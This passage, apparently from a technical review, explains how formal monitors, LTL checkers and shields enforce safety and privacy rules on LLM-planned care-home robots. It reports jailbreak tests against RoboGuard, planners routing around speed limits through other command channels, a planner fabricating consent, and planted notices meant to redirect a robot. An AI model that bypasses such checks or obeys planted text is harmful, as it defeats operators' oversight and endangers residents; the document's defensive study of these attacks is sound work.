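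Older access control models solve parts of this problem. *BlueSky: Activity Control* (Mawla, Gupta and Sandhu, 2022) compares several on ten features. Usage control, for example, rechecks permission while someone uses a resource, but does not account for related activities on other devices. Activity-centric control is the only model compared that has all ten features, but its own designers chose them. Both papers present a design rather than a tested system.

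Any translation into a formal notation can introduce errors that are easy to overlook. In one of Gupta and Sandhu's examples, Bob may turn off Tom's speaker if it is playing after midnight, and the formal version requires the time to be greater than 12. On a 24-hour clock, this lets Bob turn off the speaker all afternoon and evening but stops him at midnight. The error does no harm there because the notation is an informal first attempt, but a robot would enforce the rule as written. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, recommends checking a formal rule much as engineers check software, by deriving its consequences or running it on sample cases. Testing this rule at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. would have exposed the error.

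### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Many checks on robots are monitors. A monitor is a program that receives each step the robot is about to take and blocks it if it would violate a constraint. Schneider worked out which rules such a program can enforce when it has only the run so far to go on, with no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead. The rule has to meet three conditions:

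- Each run must be acceptable or unacceptable by itself, without comparison to other runs.
- Once a run has violated the rule, no continuation can repair it.
- Every run that violates the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

With $\hat P(\tau)$ for "run $\tau$ is acceptable", the second condition reads

$$\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma) \quad \text{for every continuation } \sigma.$$

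Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property, even if the rule has nothing to do with injury. The privacy rule about the diary qualifies because the robot breaks it at a definite step, when it moves the diary, and putting the diary back does not undo the breach. Rules of the form "never do X" generally work this way. The monitor can let the robot continue until the next step would be X, then block that step.

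These rules are easy to combine. Ten monitors that each enforce one rule together enforce all ten, and a stricter monitor still enforces the original rule. But a robot that never moves also obeys every such rule, so Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a monitor to prevent violations and to leave acceptable runs unchanged.

A rule of the form "eventually do Y" fails Schneider's third condition. Suppose the robot must eventually bring back the resident's glasses. If it hasn't returned them after an hour, it still hasn't broken the rule, because it could return them in the next minute. The same is true after a year, so a monitor would never reach a step at which it should intervene.

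A monitor can detect when a robot misses a ten-minute deadline, but if it can only stop the robot, it cannot enforce the deadline because, as Schneider explains, it cannot stop the clock. Stopping the robot in the ninth minute would only guarantee a violation. He adds that a limit on the number of steps would be enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. However, halting the robot before it delivers the glasses would satisfy that limit and still leave the resident unable to read.

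Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. It can only observe time passing or a resident walking out of a room. A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the robot is never in the room without the resident" as worded, because the resident can break it by leaving. Engineers can enforce a version that forbids the robot to enter, or to begin another cleaning step, while the resident is away. They can also program the robot to leave within a minute, though a blocked door could prevent that.

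Monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti and colleagues use edit automata to model monitors that can hold back actions, release them later and insert actions of their own. Suppose every recording in the robot's memory needs the resident's consent, which may come after the recording. A monitor can keep new images in a temporary buffer and write them to permanent memory only once the resident agrees. The consent rule is not a safety property, because a run that is unacceptable at one moment (an image without consent) can become acceptable later.

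The method works only if the run keeps returning to a point where everything so far satisfies the rule. Ligatti and colleagues show that an edit automaton can enforce "whatever the program opens, it eventually closes" for one resource but not for two. For example, if a robot has two cameras and each always starts a new recording before the resident has decided about the other's last one, a decision is always pending, and a monitor that waits until none is pending will wait forever. Giving each camera its own buffer would solve this, provided the order of events between the cameras doesn't matter.

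Buffers are of little use when a robot handles objects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. The same is true of handing over pills, so a monitor has to decide whether to allow it before the robot hands them over.

### Camera data, memory and rules that compare runs

One of Schneider's examples transfers directly to a robot's camera. The rule forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for it has two states. It starts in the state "nothing read", in which the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the monitor to the state "file read", in which it blocks every attempt to send. For the robot, an image from a resident's room takes the place of the file:

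$$\Box(\text{record} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\text{send})$$

The constraint works only if "send" covers every way the images, or facts drawn from them, can leave the robot. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hidden deep inside it. A robot has a wireless connection, diagnostic logs, perhaps a screen, and a voice. If its planner runs on a remote server, the robot must send images to choose its next action, so the constraint would stop it after its first image of the room. The constraint would also block an emergency call. Engineers can make an exception for a fixed alarm message without images, but the alarm itself reveals something about the resident.

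Privacy often requires more than keeping images inside the robot. The resident may also want nobody to learn anything about the diary from the way the robot behaves. Suppose the camera has caught a page about a quarrel with the resident's daughter, and the robot later doesn't suggest phoning her. This leaks information if the robot would have behaved differently had the page said something else. Nobody can tell from this run alone, so someone has to compare it with another in which the page is different.

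Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use that name for requirements on a whole set of runs. One of their examples is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe. All the information-flow rules they investigated turned out to be hyperproperties that no check on single runs can express. Ordinary LTL can refer to only one run at a time, so Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended it to a logic called HyperLTL, which can refer to several. In that notation the requirement for the diary is roughly

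$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'.\ \ \Box(\text{other}_\pi = \text{other}_{\pi'}) \rightarrow \Box(\text{visible}_\pi = \text{visible}_{\pi'}).$$

If any two runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have the same inputs except for the diary, the robot's visible behaviour must be the same in both. A planner that samples its outputs at random would fail this test by chance, so engineers would have to compare the probabilities of different behaviours instead.

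A monitor cannot rerun the same afternoon with a different diary on the table to check whether the robot behaves differently. Testers can do this in simulation. A difference in behaviour would prove that information from the diary is leaking, but finding no difference in a hundred pairs of runs would not prove that there is no leak.

Blocking some of a robot's behaviour can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the privacy rule. Removing behaviours until it always outputs the secret bit breaks that rule. In the care home, a robot that stops at a door because the resident is out reveals the resident's absence to everyone in the corridor.

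Schneider notes that, in practice, monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that applies to single runs. One such rule is "Never store an image from a resident's room", which a monitor can check at every step. This makes the robot somewhat less useful, since the robot will not remember where the resident keeps the spare blanket. The rule must also cover training data, because if engineers retrain the network on images from the room, those images can influence the robot's behaviour long after someone has deleted the files.

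Limits on averages are also hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system, and the expected-cost limit in a CMDP has the same structure. A monitor that follows one clearing of the table can enforce "no touches of the diary" or "at most one touch per clearing", but it cannot determine whether the average over all clearings is below 0.1 touches.

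### Thresholds learned from recordings

Some rules exist only as habits. Few care homes have a written rule about how much room a robot should leave people in a corridor, but recordings show how much room human operators have left. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) derive constraints from such recordings. For social behaviour, they used recordings of people steering robots along pavements by remote control. They write the constraint in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL and handles measured quantities such as speed and distance.

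All the recordings count as acceptable behaviour, so the team makes bad examples by distorting them, for instance by raising the robot's speed or moving it closer to people. A search program guided by a language model then proposes formulas, favouring short ones that the original recordings satisfy and the distorted recordings violate. For the pavement data, this produces a list of 17 "always" clauses. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres at all times, and another raises this to 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby.

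A program can enforce these clauses exactly, but it will also enforce the errors made in fitting them. The constraint rejects 22 per cent of the recordings it is supposed to describe. On data from a separate navigation simulator, it missed about 820 of 1,696 contacts with people (48 per cent) and flagged about 580 of 2,599 stretches without contact (22 per cent). A monitor that applied the constraint flawlessly to these data would have made the same errors.

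Still, when the team used the constraint to veto the actions of two simulated navigation programs, the share of episodes that ended in a collision with a person fell from 38.1 to 18.5 per cent for one program and from 30.1 to 5.2 per cent for the other. Their success rates hardly changed. The veto applied only if the predicted motion also brought the robot within a metre of a person or an obstacle, which probably prevented many false alarms.

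However, enforcement did not always keep the robot more than 0.48 metres from pedestrians. In five simulated missions among walking pedestrians with the constraint active, the robot came closer than that in three and collided in one. The program checks the robot's own route, but a monitor can only observe pedestrians, not control them.

The constraint's coverage depends on which distortions the team thought of. When the team left out every distortion related to crowding, the constraint kept only 4 per cent of the ability to detect crowding violations that those distortions had contributed. Nukapotula and colleagues say that their guarantees hold relative to the learned constraint. The figure of 0.48 metres also describes what operators did around passers-by on pavements. A resident with a walking frame may need more room, and no amount of pavement data would reveal that. For the trials with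 a physical robot in an office, the team used a different monitor, with a limit of one metre.

### Sorting the rules

Engineers cannot make every rule a hard constraint, and they do not need to. If a learned planner follows each rule 99.9 per cent of the time, and each rule applies 40 times a day, the robot will break each rule about 15 times a year. Clearing away a newspaper too early that often is a nuisance, but letting the wrong person get a box of pain relievers that often could kill someone.

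The people responsible for the robot can sort its rules by working through the following steps for each one:

1. Describe the worst plausible result of a single violation. An average would hide rare disasters. In matters of privacy, the resident's judgement should count for more than the engineer's.
2. Establish whether anyone can undo that result, and how quickly. A nurse can put a diary back on the table, but a visitor who has read it will not forget it.
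3. Try to state the rule in facts that the robot can check. A good test is whether two care workers, given the same twenty cases, would decide them the same way.
4. Ask whether a monitor could prevent the violation during a single run, or whether someone else's action, the clock or a comparison between runs decides the matter.

A rule should be a hard constraint if breaking it would cause severe and permanent harm. If the rule is too hard to formalise exactly, engineers can enforce a broader one that is easier to check. For example, "Do not touch any books or papers" protects a private diary without anyone having to define what is private, though the robot will also leave old newspapers on the table. If engineers cannot enforce even a broader rule, they can take away the robot's ability to cause the harm, for example by not giving it a key to the medicine cupboard. Training is enough for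 rules whose violation is mild and easy to put right, as long as someone measures how often the robot complies. For rules between these extremes, the robot can ask a person before it acts.

| Rule | Worst result of one violation | Can people undo it? | Can a program check it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fast movement with a hot drink near people | Serious burn | No | Yes, from speed and distance | Hard constraint on states |
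| No pain relievers without confirmation | Overdose | No | Yes, if it can identify the nurse and the recipient | Hard constraint on the order of events |
| Nobody learns about the resident's private life from the robot | Lasting exposure | No | Only in a stricter form | Hard constraint: store and send no images |
| Do not move private objects | Distress, lost diary | Usually | Only with reliable labels | Hard constraint for books and papers, training for the rest |
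| Bring back the glasses | Fall | Not always | Only with a deadline | Alert to staff when the deadline passes |
| Keep a polite distance in the corridor | Annoyance | Yes | Roughly | Learned threshold, with a separate hard limit against collisions |

The table shows one possible way to sort the rules for one care home. A resident who has been burgled, for example, may rank the diary above everything else in the table.

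### Dividing the work between networks and written rules

Hemken and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which neural planners and neural constraints handle the wide range of everyday situations and symbolic constraints enforce the critical rules while the robot is running. For a critical task with few variations, the robot could also switch to a symbolic planner, which is slower but accurate. They compare ways of combining neural and symbolic methods using a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz.

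| Level | How the network and the symbolic part fit together | Care-home version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network with symbolic input and output | A language model writes the task plan as a list of steps |
| 2 | A symbolic program that consults a network | A symbolic planner queries a language model about whether the newspaper is private |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic program that pass results to each other | A network proposes a plan, and a symbolic checker rejects forbidden steps |
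| 4 | A network trained on data that a symbolic program generated | A planner learns from simulated examples that follow the written rules |
| 5 | Symbolic rules inside the training objective | Training penalises plans that would move the diary |
| 6 | Symbolic reasoning inside the network itself | No such system exists |

The levels measure how closely the parts are integrated, but closer integration does not make enforcement firmer. At levels 2 and 3, a separate symbolic program still decides which plans the robot may carry out. It can rule out forbidden plans completely if every plan passes through it and its facts are right. At level 2, some of those facts come from a language model, so a wrong answer about the newspaper leads directly to a wrong plan. At levels 4 and 5, the written rules influence only the training. The robot then runs an ordinary network, so its compliance is again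 probable rather than certain.

In 2024, Hemken and colleagues judged that researchers could build systems up to levels 3 and 4, and called level 5 the next big leap. For a critical rule, moving from level 3 to level 5 would be a step backwards unless the separate checker stayed in place. Hemken and colleagues themselves doubted that the deepest integration was necessary, and proposed symbolic "red lines" for the most important rules.

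The main objection to symbolic constraints remains that writing them by hand does not scale. The amount of work depends partly on the form of the constraint. A PDDL precondition has to appear in every action that could move an object, so with 30 such actions, omitting it from one leaves a gap. A constraint on states has to be written only once because it applies whatever the robot is doing. PDDL3, an extension of PDDL, allows constraints on all the states that a plan passes through.

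Grouping reduces the work further. Gupta and Sandhu suggest writing rules for types of object and groups of users instead of for individual objects and users. In the invented care home with 2,000 combinations of object, action and person, staff could sort the objects into four groups and the actions into three. With the five groups of people, that would leave 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations, only some of which involve a critical rule. Language models can help draft the formulas, and Hemken and colleagues suggest that networks could recommend additional rules.

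Somebody still has to decide which group each new object belongs to. This is manageable for medicine, because packages carry names and the care home keeps a list of prescriptions. Private belongings have no such list, so much of the original difficulty remains for the diary.

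## Checking task plans written by language models

Once engineers have written a rule as a constraint, they can enforce it on a language model without changing the model. They put a separate program, called a checker, between the model and the robot. The model proposes a step or a whole plan, and the checker approves it, rejects it with an explanation, or replaces it with something safer.

Many constraints depend on what has already happened, so the checker has to keep track of it. For a constraint in LTL, a program can build an automaton, which is a small machine with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. If $q_k$ is the automaton's state before step $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the set of facts that the step would make true, the next state is

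$$q_{k+1} = \delta(q_k, \sigma_k),$$

where $\delta$ is the table of moves. The checker looks up $q_{k+1}$ before the robot acts. If no continuation from that state could satisfy the constraint, it refuses the step and stays in $q_k$.

### A refusal and a new plan

Suppose the care home has two constraints for the table. The robot may never move the diary, and it may move the newspaper only after the resident has agreed:

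$$\Box\,\neg\text{moved(diary)} \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\text{moved(newspaper)}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{agreed}.$$

The automaton for both needs three states: "not agreed", "agreed" and "violated". It starts each clearing in "not agreed", so consent from an earlier clearing doesn't carry over. A language model that hasn't been given the constraints might produce the following run.

| Proposed step | State before the step | Checker's response |
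|---|---|---|
| [grasp, dishes] | not agreed | Allow |
| [put down, dishes] in the kitchen | not agreed | Allow |
| [grasp, newspaper] | not agreed | Refuse: the resident has not agreed to this |
| [ask, resident] | not agreed | Allow; the resident says yes |
| [grasp, newspaper] | agreed | Allow |
| [grasp, diary] | agreed | Refuse: the diary must stay where it is |
| [finish] | agreed | Allow |

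After the first refusal, the model used the explanation to add a question to its plan. The checker could instead have inserted the question itself or told the robot to leave the newspaper. Replacing a step this way avoids a round of replanning, but engineers must prepare a suitable response for every kind of refusal.

Checking the whole plan before the robot starts would catch the diary step earlier and keep the robot from getting stuck holding a stack of plates with no permitted next step. But nobody knows the resident's answer at that point, so the robot still needs the check at each step. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) combines both kinds of check. Its gate examines each command and either rejects it, asks a person for missing information, or approves it with a contract. The contract lists conditions that must hold throughout,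 conditions for particular actions, and conditions under which the robot must abort.

Even simple checks stop many errors. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that tests only whether each action's preconditions hold, for example whether a container is open before the robot puts something into it. On 38 tasks with four language models, the gate blocked 206 actions that the robot would otherwise have attempted.

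The checker also needs information about which facts each step makes true. The step [move to, kitchen] names only a destination, but the shortest way there might lead through another resident's room. *GARV* (2026) takes this link between actions and events as an explicit input. Its verifier examines all the routes the robot might take and returns either a certificate that they satisfy the constraint or a route that violates it. If engineers can control the route, GARV also searches for the most efficient safe one that keeps the steps in the same order.

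### Turning spoken rules into an automaton

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues at Brown University built a checker of this kind that starts from rules in plain English. A language model translates each rule separately. It picks out phrases that refer to things, such as "the fridge", matches them to a fixed vocabulary, and translates the rest of the sentence into LTL. An expert in LTL then checks the formulas and corrects any errors. The researchers rely on earlier evidence that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. A program joins the approved formulas with "and" and builds one automaton from the result.

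This checker can partly enforce rules that require something to happen eventually. One of the test rules was "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". An open fridge does not yet violate this rule, but the checker can reject the planner's final step, "done", until the fridge is shut. It cannot make the planner close the fridge, so if the planner never proposes that step, the robot will keep running indefinitely or until it reaches a time limit.

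Yang and colleagues found that after a bare refusal, the planner tends to choose the same kind of step again. They therefore have a language model add an explanation to the planner's prompt. In their example, the planner proposes sending a robot from the kitchen to the bathroom. The checker rejects this because the robot must visit the living room first. The planner then proposes the living room, which the checker also rejects because the robot must visit the bedroom before that. The third plan visits the rooms in the right order. The model that writes the explanations plays no part in the checker's decisions, so a poor explanation can waste time but cannot let a forbidden step through.

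The team tested this design in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, with up to five constraints per task. One set of tests concerned the order in which the robot visited four rooms, and the other concerned everyday objects. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, with the share of completed tasks in brackets.

| Version | Room order | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% (90%) | 30% (94%) |
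| Rules in the prompt | 56% (100%) | 56% (100%) |
| Rules in the prompt, in wording revised by experts | 54% (100%) | 62% (96%) |
| Safety Chip with unchecked formulas | 84% (76%) | 94% (88%) |
| Safety Chip with expert-checked formulas | 100% (98%) | 100% (98%) |

The 100 per cent compliance rate shows only that the program worked as designed. A violation meant entering a state that the automaton marks as invalid, and the automaton blocks exactly those states. The simulator also gave the checker the true location and condition of every object. Two other results are more informative. The planner completed 98 per cent of its tasks despite the refusals, and violations returned as soon as nobody checked the translations of the rules. Mistranslated rules also blocked legitimate steps, which explains the drop in completed tasks.

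The team tested two tasks, each with up to ten constraints, on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The Safety Chip again prevented every violation, while the planner with the rules in its prompt avoided violations in 34 per cent of runs. That planner's rate was 75 per cent with fewer than five constraints and 0 per cent with more than five. In three further tests, the constraints contradicted the task, and the planners without a checker tried to finish it anyway, while the Safety Chip stopped the robot.

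All of these tests used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the figures for rules in the prompt are out of date. Newer models follow written rules much better, but the *CAPSafe* tests showed that they still sometimes break them. Unchecked translation is a more lasting concern. If a newer model translated each rule correctly with probability 0.98, and its errors were independent, it would translate all 20 of a care home's rules correctly only about two times in three.

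### A protected model that writes the constraints

An expert cannot check a formula for "respect privacy" in advance, because what it forbids depends on what is in the room. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, give the job of applying such rules to a second language model. Their system, RoboGuard, works in the following steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer supplies general rules and a list of the robot's functions, such as going to a place or inspecting an object.
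2. While the robot works, its sensors build a map of regions and objects and the connections between them.
3. The second model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule in turn, and writes LTL constraints for this particular place.
4. A program joins the constraints into one formula, $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, builds an automaton from it, and runs the planner's proposal through the automaton.
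5. If the proposal ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the program returns the safety constraints in its place.

The second model, which writes the constraints, never receives the user's instruction, so someone who manipulates the planner with a cleverly worded request can't directly influence that model. The constraints also change with the map. In one trial, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot from driving into them.

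The algorithm published by Ravichandran and colleagues rejects a whole plan if any step is forbidden, although they describe the result as a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as safety permits. For example, if the planner proposes taking away four plates and the diary, and taking the diary is forbidden, it has to make a new plan before the robot can take the plates.

RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent when an automated method had manipulated the instructions to get past the planner's own training. Each figure comes from 210 simulated trials, covering seven kinds of harmful behaviour, ten wordings of each and three environments, so 2.3 per cent is about five trials. When the researchers asked for the harmful behaviour directly, the unguarded planner complied in only 1.3 per cent of trials, and RoboGuard lowered that to 0.2 per cent. When the manipulation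 was tailored to RoboGuard's internal workings, the rate with the guard rose to 5.2 per cent. RoboGuard did not reduce success on ten harmless tasks.

In tests on a physical wheeled robot, none of 35 manipulated requests led to an unsafe plan. This is encouraging but does not show that the rate of unsafe plans is zero. If the true rate were 8 per cent and the trials were independent, 35 trials would still produce no unsafe plans about one time in twenty.

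The rate in simulation stayed above zero even though the checking step is exact. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its output always satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposes. The designer, however, wants the robot to satisfy the rule as people mean it, which one could write as $\varphi_{\text{meant}}$. The proof extends to this only if

$$\varphi_{\text{safe}} \Rightarrow \varphi_{\text{meant}},$$

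and a language model wrote $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$. The researchers trace the failures to constraints that the model left out, either because the order of events was complicated or because the danger was easy to miss. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the care home, the model might protect the diary but overlook a hospital letter under the newspaper. The program would then correctly find that no constraint forbids carrying off the letter.

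Another experiment points to the same cause. The researchers left the checking step as it was and had the second model write its constraints without reasoning first. The share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent, and to 25.7 per cent when they also made the model's sampling more random. When the model reasoned first, the extra randomness made no difference.

### New tests for every action

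*RoboSafe* (2025) has a language model write new checks as the robot works. Before each action, this guard model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, looks up similar cases in a memory, and writes short logical tests. One test checks whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the tests, and the system blocks the action if any test detects a danger.

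At the start of the task, the guard model also derives constraints on the order of steps from the instruction. Some require one action to come before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning the microwave on. Others require a follow-up action within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove. If the robot is about to violate one of these constraints, the system inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.

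*RoboSafe* tested its guard on three kinds of planner, all built on GPT-4o, by giving them dangerous and harmless instructions in a simulated home. It compared the guard with several others, including one that applies fixed rules written by people and one that has a model judge each action directly. The results are averages over the three planners.

| Guard | Dangerous instructions carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
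|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Fixed rules written by people | 66% | 91% |
| Model judges each action | 8% | 24% |
| *RoboSafe* | 5% | 89% |

The guard that judged each action directly was nearly as good at stopping dangerous actions, but it would be useless in a care home because it also stopped most harmless ones. *RoboSafe* did much less well on long tasks where the order of steps created the danger. It raised the share of safe plans from 10 to 37 per cent, far more than the other guards did, but almost two in three plans still broke a constraint or failed in some other way.

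The interpreter runs each test exactly, as RoboGuard's automaton does its formula, so the weak point is again the model that writes the tests. Nobody has time to read a new test before every movement of the arm. *RoboSafe* saves tests to its memory for later use if they run without an error, but such a test can still be wrong. For example, a test that blocks the robot only if it is holding something from the list [diary] will run without an error and let the robot take the letter.

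### Checking during reasoning, and training with a checker

Many newer language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they can discard a correct plan in the process. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of three sizes on 500 tasks written in PDDL, covering five standard planning problems such as stacking blocks and operating a lift. On the lift tasks, the largest model failed 32 times out of 100, and in 27 of those cases its reasoning had contained a valid plan that it later discarded.

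Their system therefore checks plans while the model is still reasoning. It pauses at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", has the model write down the plan it has reached so far, and passes this to a standard program for validating plans. The result determines what happens next:

- If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and keeps the plan.
- If the plan is safe but unfinished, the model continues.
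- If the plan breaks a requirement, the model receives a description of the first faulty step.
- If the same fault appears at three checks in a row, the system tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

This raised the share of valid final plans from 54.8 to 78.2 per cent for the medium-sized model and from 82.8 to 93.2 per cent for the largest. With up to three further rounds of correction after the model had finished, the largest reached 98.4 per cent. It produced no valid plan for the remaining 1.6 per cent of tasks, but these failures are not violations by a robot, because the validator rejects the plans and the robot can decline to act on them.

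Most errors in these tests were failed preconditions, such as trying to move a block with another on top of it, and few concerned safety rules. Xu and colleagues limit their guarantee to the specification that people supply, and warn that translating rules from ordinary language would weaken the guarantee.

A symbolic planner solved all 500 of these tasks, but a language model can still be useful for larger ones. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 96 much larger problems and allowed five minutes for each. The same symbolic planner solved 20, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 96 in an average of about 102 seconds. A language model can also accept tasks that nobody has described in PDDL.

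*SafeGen-LLM* mainly aims to train a model to produce safe plans without a checker at run time. The model first imitates plans that a validator has approved. It then generates several plans for each new problem, and the validator sorts them into five classes that determine the reward. From worst to best, these are unreadable plans, plans that break a safety constraint, plans with a failed precondition, plans that miss the goal, and successful plans. A plan that breaks a safety constraint always gets a lower reward than one that only misses the goal.

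After this training, a model with 14 billion parameters broke a safety constraint in one of 200 test plans, and a smaller model did so in four. Both figures may be slightly too low, because the validator stops at the first error and would miss any later violation in the same plan. When the larger model received the same problems in ordinary language, it broke a constraint in eight of 200 plans. Although these rates are low, they show that compliance after training is probable rather than certain.

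Fan and colleagues also combined their model with a checker that returns faulty plans for another attempt. Together they solved 97.5 per cent of the problems, with an average of 1.16 attempts. The untrained version of the model, with the same checker, solved 25 per cent and averaged 4.13 attempts. This suggests using both training and a checker in the care home. Training keeps the robot from waiting at the table through repeated rejected plans, and the checker stops the violations that remain.

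### What a checker needs to give certainty

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out conditions under which people can rely on a checker. It dealt with US Air Force computers shared by people with different clearances, and proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with what the user is allowed to do. Nobody must be able to tamper with the monitor, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

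A robot's checker often misses some actions because commands can reach the robot by more than one route. *ROSClaw* (2026), a system that connects language models to robots, gives the example of a limit on speed commands, which a planner could get around by using another command channel, calling a different service or changing a setting. *ROSClaw* therefore blocks every interface that is not on a permitted list, and its emergency stop works independently of the planner. A planner that writes its own control code, as the Gemini 4 models do, needs a checker between that code and the motors. A checker for task plans also cannot detect that the robot's elbow will sweep the diary off the table during [grasp, dishes], so *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes one gate for plans and another for physical actions.

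Protecting the checker from tampering means protecting the facts it relies on as well as its program files. In the run at the care-home table, the fact "agreed" allows the newspaper step. If the planner supplies that fact, it can mishear or invent the resident's answer, and the checker will then allow the step without the resident's agreement. The fact has to come from a component that the planner cannot write to, such as a separate speech recogniser or a button beside the bed.

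Language models cannot meet the size condition. Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of his day, which had more than 100,000 instructions. The automaton for the newspaper and the diary has three states. If there are eight kinds of step, its table has 24 entries, which one person can check in an afternoon. Nobody can check GPT-4o that way, or the gates in *LEASH*, which are learned models that give each instruction or action a safety score. A learned gate can also be slow. In early tests for *LEASH*, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, which adds over three minutes. The final design uses models that return only a score or a choice.

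Proving that the checker's logic is correct does not establish Anderson's conditions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies how a system should decide whether to release a high-risk action, assumes that the installation protects the verifier and leaves no path around it. Someone has to inspect the actual robot to find out whether these assumptions hold.

Engineers can use constraints written by a language model alongside constraints that an expert has checked. If a program joins them with "and", the model's additions can forbid more actions but can't permit anything the expert's constraints forbid. The care home could have a fixed ban on touching books and papers, and let a model add protection for the resident's hearing aid. A mistaken addition can still block a necessary step, such as setting down a hot pan, so the fallback actions need to be exempt from the model's additions.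 Hamed Hassani, one of RoboGuard's developers, takes a similar view in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026): "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end."

### Who may give the order

Some steps are harmless in themselves but require the right person's permission. The resident may ask the robot to put the diary in a drawer, and a visitor may not. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, separate this question from physical safety. If $S(s,a) = 1$ means that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and $\Pi_M(s,t)$ is the set of actions that mission $M$ authorises in that state at time $t$, the robot may act only if

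$$S(s,a) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a \in \Pi_M(s,t).$$

Their example is a hospital robot that has to take a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying Station 101 is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, outdated or malicious. Driving to Station 103 would be safe, but nobody with the authority to change the destination has done so.

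In *AuthGuard-R*, the operator digitally signs the mission before the robot sets out, and the system labels each piece of information with its source. Only an operator or supervisor can set the destination, the object or the permission to record. A trusted sensor can update the robot's position, and the camera can report the text of a notice, but neither can change the mission. In the care home, a note on the table that reads "please throw all this away" would count as something the robot has seen, so the robot could tell a nurse about it but could not treat it as an order.

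In a preliminary test with misleading instructions, two language models departed from the signed mission in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate blocked all 109 resulting actions. The signature proves who approved the mission and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the mission is correct, so the robot will deliver the wrong resident's pills if a nurse signs for them.

Permission can also lapse between the order and the action, or during the action. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for excavators that take instructions through a language model. The operator issues a contract specifying permitted places, actions and limits, and every command to the machine must pass through one gateway. The gateway ties each approval to one exact motion, lets the approval be used only once, and checks the permission again when the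 motion starts. In simulation, a monitor then rechecks the permission every 10 milliseconds.

The gateway blocked all 552 unauthorised or outdated commands and let through all 120 legitimate ones. A version that made its full check only at approval let through 120 of the 552 commands it should have blocked. Another version, which required the machine to be in exactly the same position when a command started as when it was approved, blocked 24 of the legitimate commands because the machine had drifted by 4 millimetres.

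A prompt refusal could not undo an action already under way. When the operator closed a site while the simulated excavator was emptying its bucket there, up to 0.33 cubic metres of soil still fell, compared with 1.23 without the monitor. The excavator also needed a planned stopping motion, because freezing the command put a heavy load on the drive that turns the machine. Similarly, if a resident changes their mind while the robot is holding the newspaper, the fallback action should put the newspaper back on the table instead of freezing the arm.

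## Computing a shield that lets the robot explore

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is bad by taking it. A care home can accept that when the robot drops a spoon, but not when it spills a hot drink on a resident. Exploration counts as safe only if the robot never enters a forbidden state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out that a learner cannot achieve this from its own experience, so someone has to supply the necessary knowledge beforehand.

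A checker for task plans contains part of that knowledge, the constraint, and can block the step that would break it. But some violations become unavoidable long before they happen. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. They therefore compute a shield from both the constraint and a model of how the world responds to actions. The shield checks every action, during and after training, and blocks any that could make a later violation unavoidable.

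### Turning a constraint into a game

The computation takes place before the robot starts to learn:

1. A program translates the LTL constraint into an automaton, as for task plans.
2. Engineers write an abstract model of the world, which lists the possible results of each action. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect the constraint, such as the pattern on the plates, but it must include every relevant result that could really occur.
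3. The program combines the two. Each combined state $g$ records the state of the automaton and the state of the model.
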